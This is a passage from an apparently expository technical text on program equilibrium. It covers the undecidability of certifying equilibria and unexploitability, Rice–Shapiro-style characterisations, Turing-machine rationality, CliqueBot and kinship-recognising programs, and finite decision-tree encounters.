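Thus (*q*, *q*) is an equilibrium exactly when *M* never halts. An algorithm can construct *q* from *M*, so a sound certifier that recognised every equilibrium could also be used to confirm, for every non-halting program, that it never halts, which is impossible. So *no sound certifier recognises every program equilibrium, even if the certifier may run forever and all the programs involved always halt*. The same argument applies to unexploitability, since *q* is unexploitable exactly when *M* never halts.

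If *M* only counts to a thousand and stops, a DefectBot padded to a few thousand characters breaks the equilibrium. If *M* instead searches the even numbers for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture, (*q*, *q*) is an equilibrium if and only if the conjecture is true. According to Pérez-Acle, there is no counterexample below 4 × 10¹⁸. The search therefore takes at least 2 × 10¹⁸ steps, and a profitable DefectBot would fill at least two billion gigabytes.

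No real tournament would accept such a file, and a length limit changes the answer. If the limit is below *s* characters, (*q*, *q*) is an equilibrium even though *M* halts, because no admissible DefectBot is long enough. Duclaux and colleagues work with a finite collection of programs that all halt against one another. In that case the question is decidable, since one can try every possible switch by either player and compare the payoffs. The search may still be infeasible in practice, because with 95 printable characters there are more than 10¹⁹⁰⁰ texts of 1,000 characters.

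The difficulty also depends on which deviations count. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) defines a best response by comparing only programs that halt against the other players' programs. The padded DefectBot meets this condition, so the argument still works. But under this definition, a procedure can at least refute every false claim that two programs that halt against each other are in equilibrium. It tries all texts as deviations, runs the matches side by side, and stops when one finishes with a higher payoff for the player who switched. The claim can be stated using only "for every", applied to deviations and step counts.

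If running forever counts as defection, finite evidence cannot always refute a claim of equilibrium either. Let *r* be any program. Let *p* cooperate with its exact copy and with every program of the form "run *r* on *y*, then cooperate", where *y* can be any text, and let it defect against everything else. Recognising these forms only requires comparing text, so *p* always halts. If *r* halts on every text, every program that *p* cooperates with also cooperates with *p*, and (*p*, *p*) is an equilibrium. If *r* runs forever on some *y*, the program "run *r* on *y*, then cooperate" never outputs a move. It counts as a defector while *p* cooperates, so its designer gets 3 and (*p*, *p*) is not an equilibrium. Recognising equilibria is therefore at least as hard as recognising programs that halt on every input. A deviation may be profitable even though no one watching the match can ever confirm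 it.

The table shows whether some procedure can confirm every true case of a claim, and whether some procedure can refute every false one.

| Claim | Running forever counts as defection | Only matches that finish count |
|---|---|---|
| *p* cooperates with *q* | confirm only | confirm and refute |
| *p* halts on every opponent | neither | true by assumption |
| *p* and *r* make the same moves against everyone | neither | refute only |
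| *p* is unexploitable | neither | refute only |
| (*p*, *q*) is a program equilibrium | neither | refute only |

Checking an equilibrium can also be undecidable in games where players see only an approximation of the payoffs. Jia and Rinard (2024) show this in *Limited-perception games* by building a halting question into what the players see.

Designers can still play an equilibrium. They need one pair of programs and a proof that the pair is an equilibrium, and for CliqueBot that proof takes two sentences. But no procedure can confirm every equilibrium that someone might propose.

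### What a finite record can settle

For behavioural claims, Pérez-Acle's Theorem 2 describes exactly which ones are semi-decidable. In a program game, a finite record is a table that lists finitely many opponents' texts and a move for each, such as "C on the text of CooperateBot, D on the text of DefectBot". A program matches the record if it makes all the listed moves, whatever it does against other opponents. The theorem then becomes:

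*A behavioural claim is semi-decidable exactly when some procedure can list a collection of finite records such that the claim is true of a program if and only if the program matches at least one of them.*

One direction is easy to prove. Given such a list, a procedure can run a program on the texts in each record, in parallel and adding more records as it goes, and confirm the claim when the program matches a record.

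The other direction depends on two facts about every semi-decidable behavioural claim. One is that such a claim stays true if a program gives more outputs. Suppose instead that the claim is true of *p* but false of *p*′, which gives every output that *p* gives and more. For any *M*, we can write a program that runs *p* and *M* side by side on each opponent. If *p* outputs a move first, the new program outputs that move, and if *M* halts first, the new program switches to *p*′. The new program therefore behaves like *p* if *M* never halts and like *p*′ if *M* halts, so confirming the claim for the new program would confirm that *M* never halts.

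The other fact is that if a confirmable claim is true of a program *p*, finitely many of *p*'s outputs must be enough to make it true. Suppose instead that the claim is true of *p* but false of every program that gives only finitely many of *p*'s outputs and otherwise runs forever. We can then write a program that runs *M* for as many steps as the opponent's text has characters, then loops forever if *M* has halted and behaves like *p* if it hasn't. If *M* halts after *s* steps, the new program outputs moves only on texts shorter than *s* characters. There are finitely many such texts, so the claim is false of the new program. If *M* never halts, the new program always behaves like *p*, so the claim is true of it. Confirming the claim would therefore again confirm that *M* never halts.

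With these two facts, we can build the list of records. For each finite table, we write a program that makes exactly the moves in the table and runs forever on every other input. We then run the confirming procedure on all these programs in parallel and list each table whose program it confirms.

A single record, the output C on the text of *q*, confirms the claim "cooperates with *q*". No finite record can confirm "halts on every opponent" or "makes the same moves as CooperateBot", because it covers only finitely many opponents. The denials of these two claims cannot always be confirmed either, because further outputs can make them false. Both denials are true of a program that runs forever on every text, but that program produces no outputs, so its record does not rule out CooperateBot, for which both denials are false.

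A more precise version of Rice's theorem depends on whether a non-trivial behavioural claim is true of the program that runs forever on every input. If it is, no procedure can confirm the claim for every program that satisfies it. If it is not, no procedure can refute the claim for every program that violates it.

The theorem also requires that a procedure can list the records. Consider the claim that a program outputs C on the text of at least one program that never halts when run without input. A single output makes this claim true, but no procedure can list the texts that qualify. If a procedure could confirm the claim whenever it is true, we could confirm that a program *M* never halts by applying the procedure to a program that outputs C only on the text of *M*.

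The older Rice–Shapiro theorem is a parallel result about the functions that programs compute. A semi-decidable property is true of a function exactly when it is true of some finite part of it. Pérez-Acle extends this to everything an observer can see a program do, including publishing three values and then running forever without a final output. In a program game, the only visible event is the move, so the two theorems give the same test.

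Both theorems are about programs that may run forever, and the pattern can fail for programs that always halt. In 1958 Richard Friedberg described a property that a procedure can confirm for such programs even though no finite table of outputs settles it. Besides the program's outputs, the procedure uses the program's position in a list of all programs, which is information about its text.

Text matters even more for unexploitability and equilibrium, because opponents read it. Let *K* be CliqueBot, and let *K*′ be a different text that cooperates only with the text of *K*. The two programs make the same move against every opponent. But *K* is unexploitable and *K*′ is not, because *K*′ cooperates with *K*, which defects against any text other than its own. Even a complete table of a program's moves against every opponent would therefore not show whether the program is unexploitable. Neither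 unexploitability nor equilibrium is behavioural, so neither theorem applies to them, and the argument with *q* is needed instead.

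## What is ruled out: playing best against every opponent

A designer who doesn't know which program the opponent will submit might want a program that does as well as possible against every opponent. In the 1980s and 1990s, economists studied whether such a program could exist, because game theory assumes perfectly rational players and they wanted to know whether a computer could be one.

Whether a program can play best against every opponent depends on what "best" applies to. Rubinstein (1998), in the chapter *Computability Constraints in Games*, distinguishes rationality in choosing a move from rationality in choosing a program. A program makes the best move if no other move would earn more against the move the opponent actually makes. It is the best program against an opponent if no other program would earn more against that opponent's program.

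In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a program can always make the best move and still score less than another program would against the same opponent. DefectBot always makes the best move, but it gets only 1 against CliqueBot, while a copy of CliqueBot gets 2. Since DefectBot makes the best move against every opponent in this game, the impossibility results about moves concern other games.

### Making the best move

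Binmore (1987), in *Modeling Rational Players*, treats players as Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of a program, and supposes that before play they exchange code numbers that encode their whole programs. In a passage that Barasz and colleagues quote, Binmore rejects the idea that a rational player may simply assume that opponents reason the same way, and holds that "rational behavior should include the capacity to exploit bad play by the opponents".

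The obvious way to play best against every opponent is to run the opponent's program and choose the best reply to its move. If the opponent does the same, neither program ever finishes. According to *Common reasoning in games* (Cubitt and Sugden, 2014), Binmore took this regress to show that perfect rationality is "an unattainable ideal". But the regress rules out only the method of running the opponent's program. As Rubinstein points out, a program might instead work out the best reply from the opponent's text.

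In 1990 Luca Anderlini proved that no Turing machine always plays the correct move given its opponent's choice. Rubinstein, who credits Binmore and Anderlini with many of the ideas, shows how such a proof works. One of the examples is the Battle of the Sexes, a game in which both players want to make the same choice but disagree about which:

| | Column plays *a* | Column plays *b* |
|---|---|---|
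| Row plays *a* | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Row plays *b* | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

Row's best move is always to match Column. Suppose a Row program that runs forever counts as playing *a*, and a Column program that runs forever counts as playing *b*. For any Row program *R*, Column can submit a contrarian program that runs *R* on the contrarian's own text and outputs the opposite move. If *R* runs forever, so does the contrarian, so Row plays *a* and Column plays *b*. Row fails to match Column whether or not *R* halts, so no Row program makes the best move against every opponent.

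The result changes if both players' default move is *b*. Row can then submit a program that runs Column's program on the text of Row's program and copies its move. If Column's program never outputs a move, neither does Row's, and both play *b*. Rubinstein generalises this by showing that whenever the two default moves form a Nash equilibrium, each player has a program that makes the best move against every opponent. The impossibility therefore depends on the rule for default moves, which the usual description of a game doesn't include. Rubinstein also doubts that the impossibility reveals much about the limits of rational behaviour, and finds limits on time, memory and observation more interesting.

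Anderlini showed that the impossibility remains even if all the machines are economically optimising, and attributes this to the fact that no machine can always decide whether a player is rational. For a simple example, suppose Row's program always plays *a*, and Column's program makes the best move against it only by outputting *a* when given the text of Row's program. By Rice's theorem, no procedure can decide, for every program Column could submit, whether the program does this.

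### What a narrower set of opponents restores

Canning's *Rationality, Computability, and Nash Equilibrium* (1992) shows that players can act rationally if they face only a natural subset of solvable games and only opponents who use rational algorithms. The outcome is then a Nash equilibrium. Rational play is also possible for many other combinations of games and opponents, which Canning calls domains, but each needs its own algorithm, and none is rational on all of them.

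The Battle of the Sexes with different default moves illustrates why no program plays best against every opponent. If Column's program always halts, Row's program can run it and copy its move. But if Column's program also runs its opponent and copies the move, both programs run forever and each player gets 0. Row does better against this copying program with one that always plays *a*, because Column then plays *a* too and Row gets 2. But always playing *a* gets Row 0 against a Column program that always plays *b*.

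More computing power does not remove the problem if both players receive it. *Reflective Oracles* (2015) considers players with an oracle that can tell whether any ordinary program halts. Such a player can predict any ordinary program but cannot, in general, predict another player with the same oracle. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) instead gives all players the same reflective oracle, which answers questions about programs that consult it. This oracle can answer at random when either fixed answer would be wrong, so a contrarian has no fixed answer to contradict. No ordinary program can compute it.

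### A known opponent with no computable best reply

In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, two players play infinitely many rounds. A strategy is a rule that gives the next move for every history of moves, and it is computable if a program can carry it out. The difficulty arises even against one opponent whose strategy is completely known.

Earlier work had mostly studied strategies for finite automata, which are programs with a fixed amount of memory. Every automaton has a best reply that another automaton can play, but finding it may require a more powerful machine. A Turing machine can always find it, but Nachbar and Zame (1996) show in *Non-computable strategies and discounted repeated games* that letting the players be Turing machines does not solve the problem. In a large class of repeated games, including the Prisoner's Dilemma, some strategies that a Turing machine can play have no best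 reply that a Turing machine can play. Their result is for discounted games, in which later rounds count for less.

A best reply to these strategies does exist as a rule, but no program computes it. Dargaj and Simonsen (2020), in *A Complete Characterization of Infinitely Repeated Two-Player Games having Computable Strategies*, explain the tools behind such results, which are easiest to apply when a player's payoff is the long-run average over all rounds. Number all programs 1, 2, 3 and so on. Player 2 begins by cooperating and treats player 1's move in round *n* as an answer about what program *n* does when its input is the number *n*:

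- If the program halts with output 0, the correct move is C.
- If it halts with any other output, the correct move is D.
- If it never halts, both moves are acceptable.

Player 2 does not need to know the correct answer in advance. In each round, player 2 runs the programs from all earlier rounds for a little longer. If one of them halts and shows that player 1 answered wrongly, player 2 defects forever.

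If player 1 never gives a wrong answer, player 2 always cooperates and player 1 averages at least 2. After one wrong answer, player 1 eventually faces permanent defection and averages at most 1, since the finitely many rounds before that do not affect the long-run average.

Every computable strategy gives at least one wrong answer. For any such strategy, we can write a program that, given *n*, works out player 1's move in round *n* and outputs 1 if it is C and 0 if it is D. This program has some number *e* in the list. If player 1 plays C in round *e*, program *e* halts with output 1 on input *e*, so the correct move was D. If player 1 plays D, the output is 0 and the correct move was C. Every computable strategy therefore averages at most 1. The best reply is to play C in exactly the rounds that require it, which no program can do.

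This simple version does not carry over directly to discounted games, where the loss from a punishment in the distant future may be smaller than the extra point from defecting now. It also leaves player 2 with 0 in every round in which player 1 defects and player 2 still cooperates. By contrast, Nachbar and Zame's strategies belong to subgame-perfect equilibria, in which neither player could gain by switching strategy after any history of play.

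For average payoffs, Dargaj and Simonsen determine exactly which two-player games have computable strategies without computable best replies. They are the games in which some player can earn more than their minmax payoff, the most they can get when the opponent chooses moves to keep their payoff down. The Prisoner's Dilemma is one of these games, since the minmax payoff is 1 and a player can earn up to 3. Rock-paper-scissors is not, because every move can be beaten. The best reply to a computable strategy there is to compute the opponent's next move and beat it every time.

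In a one-round program game based on the Prisoner's Dilemma, every program has a best reply, because there are only four possible payoffs and one of them must be the highest that any program can get against it. But no algorithm can find a best reply to every opponent. The program *q* from the argument about recognising equilibria contains a program *M*. If *M* never halts, the only best reply to *q* is an exact copy of *q*. If *M* halts, a sufficiently long DefectBot does better than the copy. An algorithm that found best replies could therefore be used to solve the halting problem.

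### No program is best against every program

No program can do at least as well as every other program against every opponent. Barasz and colleagues show this by constructing, for any program *X*, an opponent *Y* that cooperates with every program except *X*. *X* gets at most 1 against *Y*, but another program that always defects gets 3. Even if *X* is DefectBot, a copy of it with an added comment gets 3, because *Y* treats the copy as a different program.

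This argument doesn't depend on undecidability. *Y* only compares its opponent's text with the text of *X*, so it always halts, and the argument works even in a language where every program halts. More generally, a program can reward or punish its opponents for any feature of their code.

The problem remains even if text comparison is ruled out. Barasz and colleagues study modal agents, programs whose moves depend only on what they can prove about how their opponent plays against them and against certain simpler programs. One modal agent, TrollBot, cooperates with a program if and only if Peano arithmetic, a standard system of axioms for the whole numbers, proves that the program cooperates with DefectBot. A program that does as well as possible against DefectBot must defect against it, so TrollBot defects against that program, which then gets at most 1 against TrollBot. But a program that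 cooperates with DefectBot and defects against TrollBot gets 3 against TrollBot, so no program can do as well as possible against both opponents.

TrollBot is an example of a general problem. If two modal agents behave differently against some modal agent, then there is a modal agent that cooperates with the first and defects against the second, and another that does the reverse. So neither of the two does at least as well as the other against every opponent. TrollBot does not depend on undecidability, because if all programs halted, it could run its opponent on DefectBot's text.

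A family of programs called WaitFairBot exploits the limits of proof instead. For each number *K*, WaitFairBot*ₖ* looks for a proof that its opponent cooperates with it, and in that proof it may assume that no *K*-fold chain of proofs ends in a contradiction. Barasz and colleagues state that any modal agent that defects against DefectBot does not reach mutual cooperation with WaitFairBot*ₖ* once *K* is large enough.

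The proof sketch evaluates a match in numbered stages, starting from 0. A statement counts as provable at a given stage if it held at all earlier stages, and each program's actual move is the one it eventually settles on. WaitFairBot*ₖ* defects at every stage up to and including *K*, just as DefectBot does. It can cooperate later only if its opponent has cooperated at every stage from *K* onwards. A modal agent that defects against DefectBot settles on defection after some finite number of stages. If *K* is larger than that number, the agent also defects against WaitFairBot*ₖ* at stage *K*, so WaitFairBot*ₖ* never cooperates.

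CooperateBot gets 2 against every WaitFairBot, so mutual cooperation is possible. For any particular *K*, there is also a modal agent that defects against DefectBot and cooperates with WaitFairBot*ₖ*, but that agent fails for some larger *K*. An outside observer can calculate how all these matches end. No modal agent succeeds for every *K*, because each can use only a limited number of assumptions about which proofs are possible.

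Barasz and colleagues do not expect programs like TrollBot to arise naturally. They leave open whether a useful definition of optimality could take this into account.

### Why program equilibrium is still possible

In an equilibrium, each program has to be a best reply only to the program that the other player has submitted, not to every program they could have submitted.

CliqueBot, for example, does not play best against every opponent. It gets 1 against a program that cooperates with everything except CliqueBot, whereas DefectBot would get 3 against the same program. It also gets 1 against FairBot, where mutual cooperation would give it 2. Two copies of CliqueBot are still in equilibrium, because each is a best reply to the other.

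Neither copy of CliqueBot makes the best move, since defecting against an opponent that cooperates would earn 3. But a designer can't change that move without changing the program, and CliqueBot defects against any changed program. This is enough to prove that the pair is an equilibrium, without a method for finding best replies to other programs.

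## Comparing texts and restricting the language

Players can avoid undecidable questions by writing programs that compare texts, as CliqueBot does, or by agreeing on a language so simple that an algorithm can answer every question about its programs. Between two players, comparing texts is enough to reach every payoff that a program equilibrium can give, but both players have to submit the same file.

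### A program that recognises its own text

In an unpublished 1984 paper, R. P. McAfee described a program that cooperates only with copies of itself. Howard (1988) reached the same result independently in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*. Howard calls the program MIRROR and gives a 37-line self-recognition routine for it in BASIC. The first 18 lines are instructions, the next 18 repeat those instructions as data, and the last line marks the end. The routine reads the opponent's text line by line and compares it with the data twice, first as instructions and then as data, stopping at the first difference. Because it uses the data twice, it can check all 37 lines without storing a copy of the data.

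Tennenholtz can write the same program with a single comparison, because the language in *Program Equilibrium* has built-in names for the players' programs.

Two copies of CliqueBot form a program equilibrium, because a designer who switches to any other text faces defection and gets at most 1 instead of 2. The proof doesn't depend on what the new program does, or even on whether it halts.

CliqueBot can also do well in a mixed population. Howard imagines a tournament between five copies of MIRROR and five programs that always defect, where each program plays every other program once. Each defector gets 1 in each of its nine games, for a total of 9. Each MIRROR gets 1 in its five games against defectors and 2 in its four games against other copies, for a total of 13. If the whole population is copies of MIRROR, every game ends in mutual cooperation, and a small group of invading programs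 would score worse than the copies.

### Every individually rational payoff

Tennenholtz's second theorem extends the idea to other payoffs and other games. Its programs may randomise, for instance by cooperating with probability 3/4. A list of payoffs, one for each player, is feasible if the players can get those payoffs on average by choosing their moves at random, independently of one another. The list is individually rational if every player gets at least their minmax payoff, which is the most they can get when the others play to keep it as low as possible. The theorem is that *the payoffs of program equilibria are exactly those that are feasible and individually rational*.

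To build an equilibrium with a given payoff, first choose the probabilities with which each player should make each move. All players then submit the same text. It lists these probabilities and, for each player who might deviate, the probabilities with which the others should move to hold that player to the minmax payoff. When the program runs for a given player, it works as follows:

1. Compare the program of each other player with this text.
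2. If one of them differs, make the move that punishes the player who submitted it, and stop.
3. If all of them match, make this player's move in the agreed plan.

A player who submits a different text gets at most their minmax payoff, and the plan gives them at least that much, so nobody gains by switching.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, let Row cooperate with probability *x* and Column with probability *y*. On average, Row gets 1 − *x* + 2*y* and Column gets 1 − *y* + 2*x*. Each player's minmax payoff is 1. Suppose the plan has Column always cooperate and Row cooperate with probability 3/4. Then Row gets 2.25 and Column gets 1.5. This is an equilibrium even though it favours Row, because if Column submits any other program, Row's program defects and Column gets at most 1. If Row instead cooperates with probability only 1/4, Row gets 2.75 and Column gets 0.5. That plan is not an equilibrium,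 because Column could submit DefectBot and get at least 1.

In some games the punishment has to be random. In the Battle of the Sexes, Row gets 2 if both play *a*, 1 if both play *b*, and 0 otherwise. If Column always plays *a* or always plays *b*, Row can match it and get at least 1. But if Column plays *a* with probability 1/3, Row gets 2/3 on average from either move, which is Row's minmax payoff.

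In the same game, each player would get 1.5 on average if they could toss a coin together and both play *a* on heads and *b* on tails. The theorem leaves this result out because each program randomises separately. Their payoffs add up to 3 only if their moves always match, and separate random choices always match only if neither player is really randomising. Tennenholtz points out this restriction and leaves mixtures of programs for further study. The restriction makes no difference in the Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs used here, where separate randomising can produce every average of the four results.

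With two players whose programs randomise separately, a more powerful language would not add any equilibrium payoffs, even if it let programs decide every question about each other's behaviour. No equilibrium can give a player less than their minmax payoff, because the player could submit a program that ignores the opponent and moves with probabilities that guarantee that amount. Comparing texts already yields everything above this limit, so *undecidability removes no individually rational payoff from the set of program equilibria*.

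Tennenholtz proves the theorem for a language without loops. Its programs can store values, compare two items, branch on the result and make a move. In a two-player game, such a program can check nothing about its opponent except whether the two texts match. In a given role, it therefore has at most two responses, one to its own text and one to every other text. Anyone can work out both by following the branches. Nobody can write a contrarian program this way, because the language has no instruction for running or predicting another program.

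The equilibria don't depend on this restriction. CliqueBot works equally well in Python, where most questions about its opponents' behavior are undecidable, because it only compares their source code with its own.

### One added space

CliqueBot cooperates only with exact copies of itself, so two people who both have the idea may write programs that defect against each other. Howard notes that anyone can make a new self-recognising program by adding a few spaces to one line of his program and changing the matching line of data. The new program cooperates with its own copies but not with Howard's original. If one designer submits the original and the other submits the new version, each gets 1, although both intended to cooperate with programs like their own.

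Howard also considers the objection that two players with identical programs are one individual, so they aren't playing a Prisoner's Dilemma. In reply, Howard suggests programs that compare only the subroutine they use to play this game. The programs could differ in everything else, even in their records of earlier games, and still cooperate. Howard adds that one could write two different programs, each of which recognises the other but not itself.

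Comparing subroutines makes cooperation less brittle, but a program might contain the right subroutine and never use it. The green-beard effect in biology has a similar weakness. A gene gives its carriers a visible mark and makes them help others with the mark, so a mutant that has the mark but doesn't help can exploit them. Howard's original program avoids this problem because its whole text serves as the mark. For a subroutine to be equally safe, something has to guarantee that it determines the move, and in a universal language no procedure can check this for every program. The organiser could provide the guarantee by requiring every program to have a labelled section and running only that section to get the move.

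The obvious repair, cooperating with every program that behaves the same way, fails because no procedure can decide whether two arbitrary programs do. A program can recognise its own text but not every other program that computes the same function. The answer to Levine and Szentes's title question, *Can A Turing Player Identify Itself?*, therefore depends on whether "itself" means the program's text or the function it computes.

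### Kinship between programs

A program can check many relations that lie between identical text and identical behaviour. In *Mutual Cooperation and Unilateral Altruism in a One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma*, Nakayama proves that for every decidable relation between texts, some program cooperates with exactly the opponents to which its text bears that relation. The proof uses Kleene's recursion theorem to give the program access to its own text. CliqueBot is the case where the relation is identity.

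An earlier paper, Nakayama's *Kinship-Recognition and Self-Sacrifice in Prisoners' Dilemma*, constructs a wider relation of this kind. It uses a few instructions that have no effect, such as one that sets a variable to the value it already has. A program's descendants are the texts made by adding any number of these instructions to its end. Two programs are kin if they descend from a common ancestor. To test for kinship, one can delete these instructions from the end of both texts and compare what is left.

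A kinship-recognising program cooperates with its kin and defects against all other programs. Its descendants have extra instructions, but these don't change what the program does, so they behave the same way. The program and its descendants form an infinite family whose members all cooperate with one another.

Any two members of the family form an equilibrium. If one designer switches to another member, the two programs still cooperate and the designer still gets 2. If the designer switches to a program outside the family, the opponent defects and the designer gets at most 1.

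However wide the family is, it must leave out some programs that behave exactly like its members, because membership is decidable, while behaving exactly like a given program is not. Let *z* be one of these programs. Then *z* cooperates with every member, but every member defects against *z*. Nakayama calls *z* altruistic because it gets the lowest payoff in each of these matches and gives its opponent the highest. It also defects against its own copy, because that copy isn't a member either.

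Careless editing can produce such a program. Suppose someone adds a space to one of the instructions in Howard's routine but forgets to change the data. The edited program still checks for the original text, so it cooperates with the original, which finds a difference and defects. The person who added the space gets 0. Changing the data to match would have led to mutual defection and a payoff of 1.

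Nakayama finds that kinship-recognising programs are evolutionarily stable and that altruistic programs are not. A program outside the kinship-recognising family gets at most 1 against a member, while members get the mutual-cooperation payoff against each other. An altruistic program therefore does worse against members than they do against each other, and it tends to die out.

Members of different families still defect against each other, even though they all recognise kin by the same method. It would help if they could recognise any kinship-recognising program, whatever its ancestor, but Nakayama shows that this is impossible. No procedure can confirm every program that recognises its kin, and none can confirm every program that fails to. Whether a program recognises its kin depends on its response to infinitely many opponents, so the question is harder than the halting problem.

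Nakayama concludes that kinship recognition is one of the logically maximal extensions of CliqueBot. That seems too strong, because a designer can widen the relation and keep it decidable, for instance by also ignoring comments or variable names. These changes make cooperation less brittle among people who start from the same program, but they do little for two strangers who wrote their cooperative programs independently, because their texts may have nothing in common.

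### Decision trees with conditions on the other player

If players use a simple enough language, they can refer to each other's behaviour directly, as in the decision trees of van der Hoek and colleagues. Each branching point in these finite trees has two branches, one with a condition and the other with its negation, and each branch leads to a move. The conditions are statements about what the players do, combined with "and", "or" and "not". In games with several rounds, they can refer to past and future moves, and a player's condition may refer to the player's own moves.

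An encounter is a set of trees, one for each player. An outcome consists of one complete path through each tree, and it is coherent if every condition along those paths is true in that outcome.

In the one-round Prisoner's Dilemma, a tree amounts to a single condition. The player cooperates if it is true and defects if it is false. Suppose that each player's condition is that the other cooperates. There are four outcomes to check:

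| Row's move | Column's move | Row's condition: Column cooperates | Column's condition: Row cooperates | Coherent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | C | true, so Row should cooperate | true, so Column should cooperate | yes |
| C | D | false, so Row should defect | true, so Column should cooperate | no |
| D | C | true, so Row should cooperate | false, so Column should defect | no |
| D | D | false, so Row should defect | false, so Column should defect | yes |

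Mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both coherent. Neither outcome has one player cooperating while the other defects, so neither player can be exploited.

The exact wording of the conditions doesn't matter. If Column's condition is instead that Row does not fail to cooperate, the same two outcomes are coherent. Players using these trees can therefore cooperate without having written the same text, which CliqueBots cannot do.

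### Several coherent outcomes, or none

An encounter can have any number of coherent outcomes from none to all four, as these examples from van der Hoek and colleagues show:

| Row cooperates if and only if | Column cooperates if and only if | Coherent outcomes (Row, Column) |
|---|---|---|
| Row defects | any condition | none |
| always | Row cooperates | (C, C) |
| Column cooperates | Row cooperates | (C, C), (D, D) |
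| both cooperate | at least one cooperates | (C, C), (D, C), (D, D) |
| Row cooperates | Column cooperates | all four |

If there are several coherent outcomes, the trees don't determine what the players do. If there are none, no combination of moves satisfies everyone's conditions. Van der Hoek and colleagues compare this with how a game can have several Nash equilibria or, if players can't randomise, none. But a program game needs one move from each player, so it would need rules for both cases.

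Coherence does not depend on payoffs, and whether two trees are in equilibrium can depend on those extra rules. Suppose that each player cooperates if and only if the other does, and that an encounter with no coherent outcome counts as mutual defection. If the rules select mutual cooperation whenever it is coherent, the two trees are in equilibrium. Row's move matches Column's in every coherent outcome, so Column cannot get more than 2 by switching trees, and the same holds for Row. If the rules select mutual defection instead, each player gets 1. Column could then get 2 by switching to unconditional cooperation, which leaves mutual cooperation as the only coherent outcome, so the original trees are not in equilibrium.

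A player can avoid the ambiguity by using a stranger condition, under which it cooperates if and only if the opponent cooperates or it defects itself. Of the four possible outcomes, only mutual cooperation is consistent with this tree, so two such trees have exactly one coherent outcome, and a tree facing DefectBot has none. If the lack of a coherent outcome counts as mutual defection, the two trees are in equilibrium and each player gets 2. The punishment then comes entirely from the rule for incoherent encounters, which has the same role as the default move for programs that run forever.

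Van der Hoek and colleagues also identify encounters that always have exactly one coherent outcome. If the dependencies between decisions never form a circle, the decisions can be settled in order, starting with those that depend on nothing else. This covers all trees whose conditions refer only to past moves. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, two players who begin by cooperating and then copy each other's previous move have only one coherent outcome, in which they always cooperate. In a single round there are no past moves, so if two players each want to cooperate only if the other does, their decisions must depend on each other, which creates a circle.

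Because the trees are finite, a procedure can always find the coherent outcomes by checking every outcome. This can take very long when there are many players, since 50 players with two moves each have more than 10¹⁵ outcomes. Checking one outcome is quick, but van der Hoek and colleagues prove that deciding whether any coherent outcome exists is NP-complete. The problem is therefore as hard as any problem whose positive answers are quick to check, and nobody knows a method that solves all such problems quickly.

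The proof translates a standard NP-complete problem into an encounter. The problem is to find out whether a logical formula is true for some choice of "true" or "false" for its variables. The encounter has one player for each variable, whose two moves stand for "true" and "false" and are both always allowed. A further player has a tree that is consistent only with outcomes in which the formula is true. The coherent outcomes then correspond exactly to the choices that make the formula true, so finding out whether one exists solves the original problem. Counting the coherent outcomes is at least as hard as finding out whether there are any.

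The trees replace an undecidable question with a decidable one that is sometimes slow to answer. A one-round game between two players has only four outcomes to check, so speed is not a problem there. But a condition such as "I cooperate if and only if you do" is still ambiguous, because it fits both mutual cooperation and mutual defection. Modal agents, another restricted class, avoid this ambiguity because their moves depend on what they can prove about each other, and every match between two of them has exactly one result.

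## Certifiers that may leave a program unjudged

Players who want to use a universal language and never cooperate with a defector need a sound certifier, and a sound certifier that always answers must leave some cooperative programs uncertified. How much a player loses depends on how often other designers submit the programs that the certifier misses.

### Too little time, or no evidence at all

For the property "cooperates with *p*", the only obstacle is time. The certifier can confirm any cooperator by running it until it moves. But *p* has to move at some point, so the certifier must stop and will miss any cooperator that has not moved by then. No fixed time limit is long enough for all cooperators, although a longer wait would be enough to confirm any particular one.

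For "is unexploitable" and "is an equilibrium", even unlimited time is not enough, because neither property is semi-decidable.

In both situations the certifier misses infinitely many programs. If it missed only finitely many, someone could add their texts to a list of approved programs, and the enlarged certifier would be sound and complete. For "cooperates with *p*" it would also always answer, which Rice's theorem rules out. For unexploitability it would confirm every true case, which is also impossible. Pérez-Acle gives this argument for properties that are not semi-decidable, and it also works for a certifier with a deadline.

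### A missed program about as long as the certifier

According to Pérez-Acle's Proposition 3.10, if a sound certificate checker is *n* bits long, some program complies with the rule but has no certificate, and that program's length is *n* bits plus a constant that does not depend on the checker. The proposition covers the rules discussed earlier for which no procedure can confirm every true case, such as "never perform a forbidden operation".

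For that rule, the proof uses the contrarian described earlier, which searches for a certificate of its own safety and performs the forbidden operation if it finds one. A sound checker accepts no such certificate, so the search never ends and the program never breaks the rule. The contrarian consists of the checker's text plus a fixed amount of code for searching and acting. In Pérez-Acle's four examples, the checkers were 64 to 409 characters long and the additional code was 938 to 949 characters long.

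A similar program can be built for unexploitability. The program *q* from the argument about recognising equilibria contains a program *M* and is unexploitable exactly when *M* never halts. Let *K* be any sound certifier of unexploitable programs, even one that may run forever. Let *u* be the version of *q* in which *M* runs *K* on the text of *u*, halts if *K* certifies *u*, and otherwise runs forever.

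If *K* certified *u*, *M* would halt and *u* would be exploitable, so the certificate would be false. Since *K* is sound, it never certifies *u*. *M* therefore never halts, so *u* is unexploitable, and two copies of *u* form an equilibrium that *K*'s certificates cannot identify. Again, *u* is only a fixed amount longer than *K*.

Like *q*, *u* runs *M* for only as many steps as the opponent's text has characters, and this limit is essential. In Pérez-Acle's proof for the rule "answer every input", the program searches for a certificate and is meant to return 0 if none exists, but in that case an unlimited search runs forever. Limiting the search by the input's size, as *u* does, repairs the proof.

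The argument that *u* is unexploitable depends on *K* being sound. A stronger certifier that can use *K*'s soundness may certify *u*, but it will miss another program. The proposition also does not rule out that a certifier misses short programs. The equilibrium based on Goldbach's conjecture needs only a few lines of code, and nobody currently knows whether a certifier that accepts it is sound.

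### How random programs behave

Pérez-Acle used a simple machine whose registers hold whole numbers to measure how often ordinary programs cause difficulties. One of the machine's instructions is the forbidden operation. If a program ever uses this operation, running it for long enough will reveal the first use, and the same is true of the output C. The measurements therefore also suggest how many cooperators a certifier would miss if it ran each opponent for a fixed number of steps.

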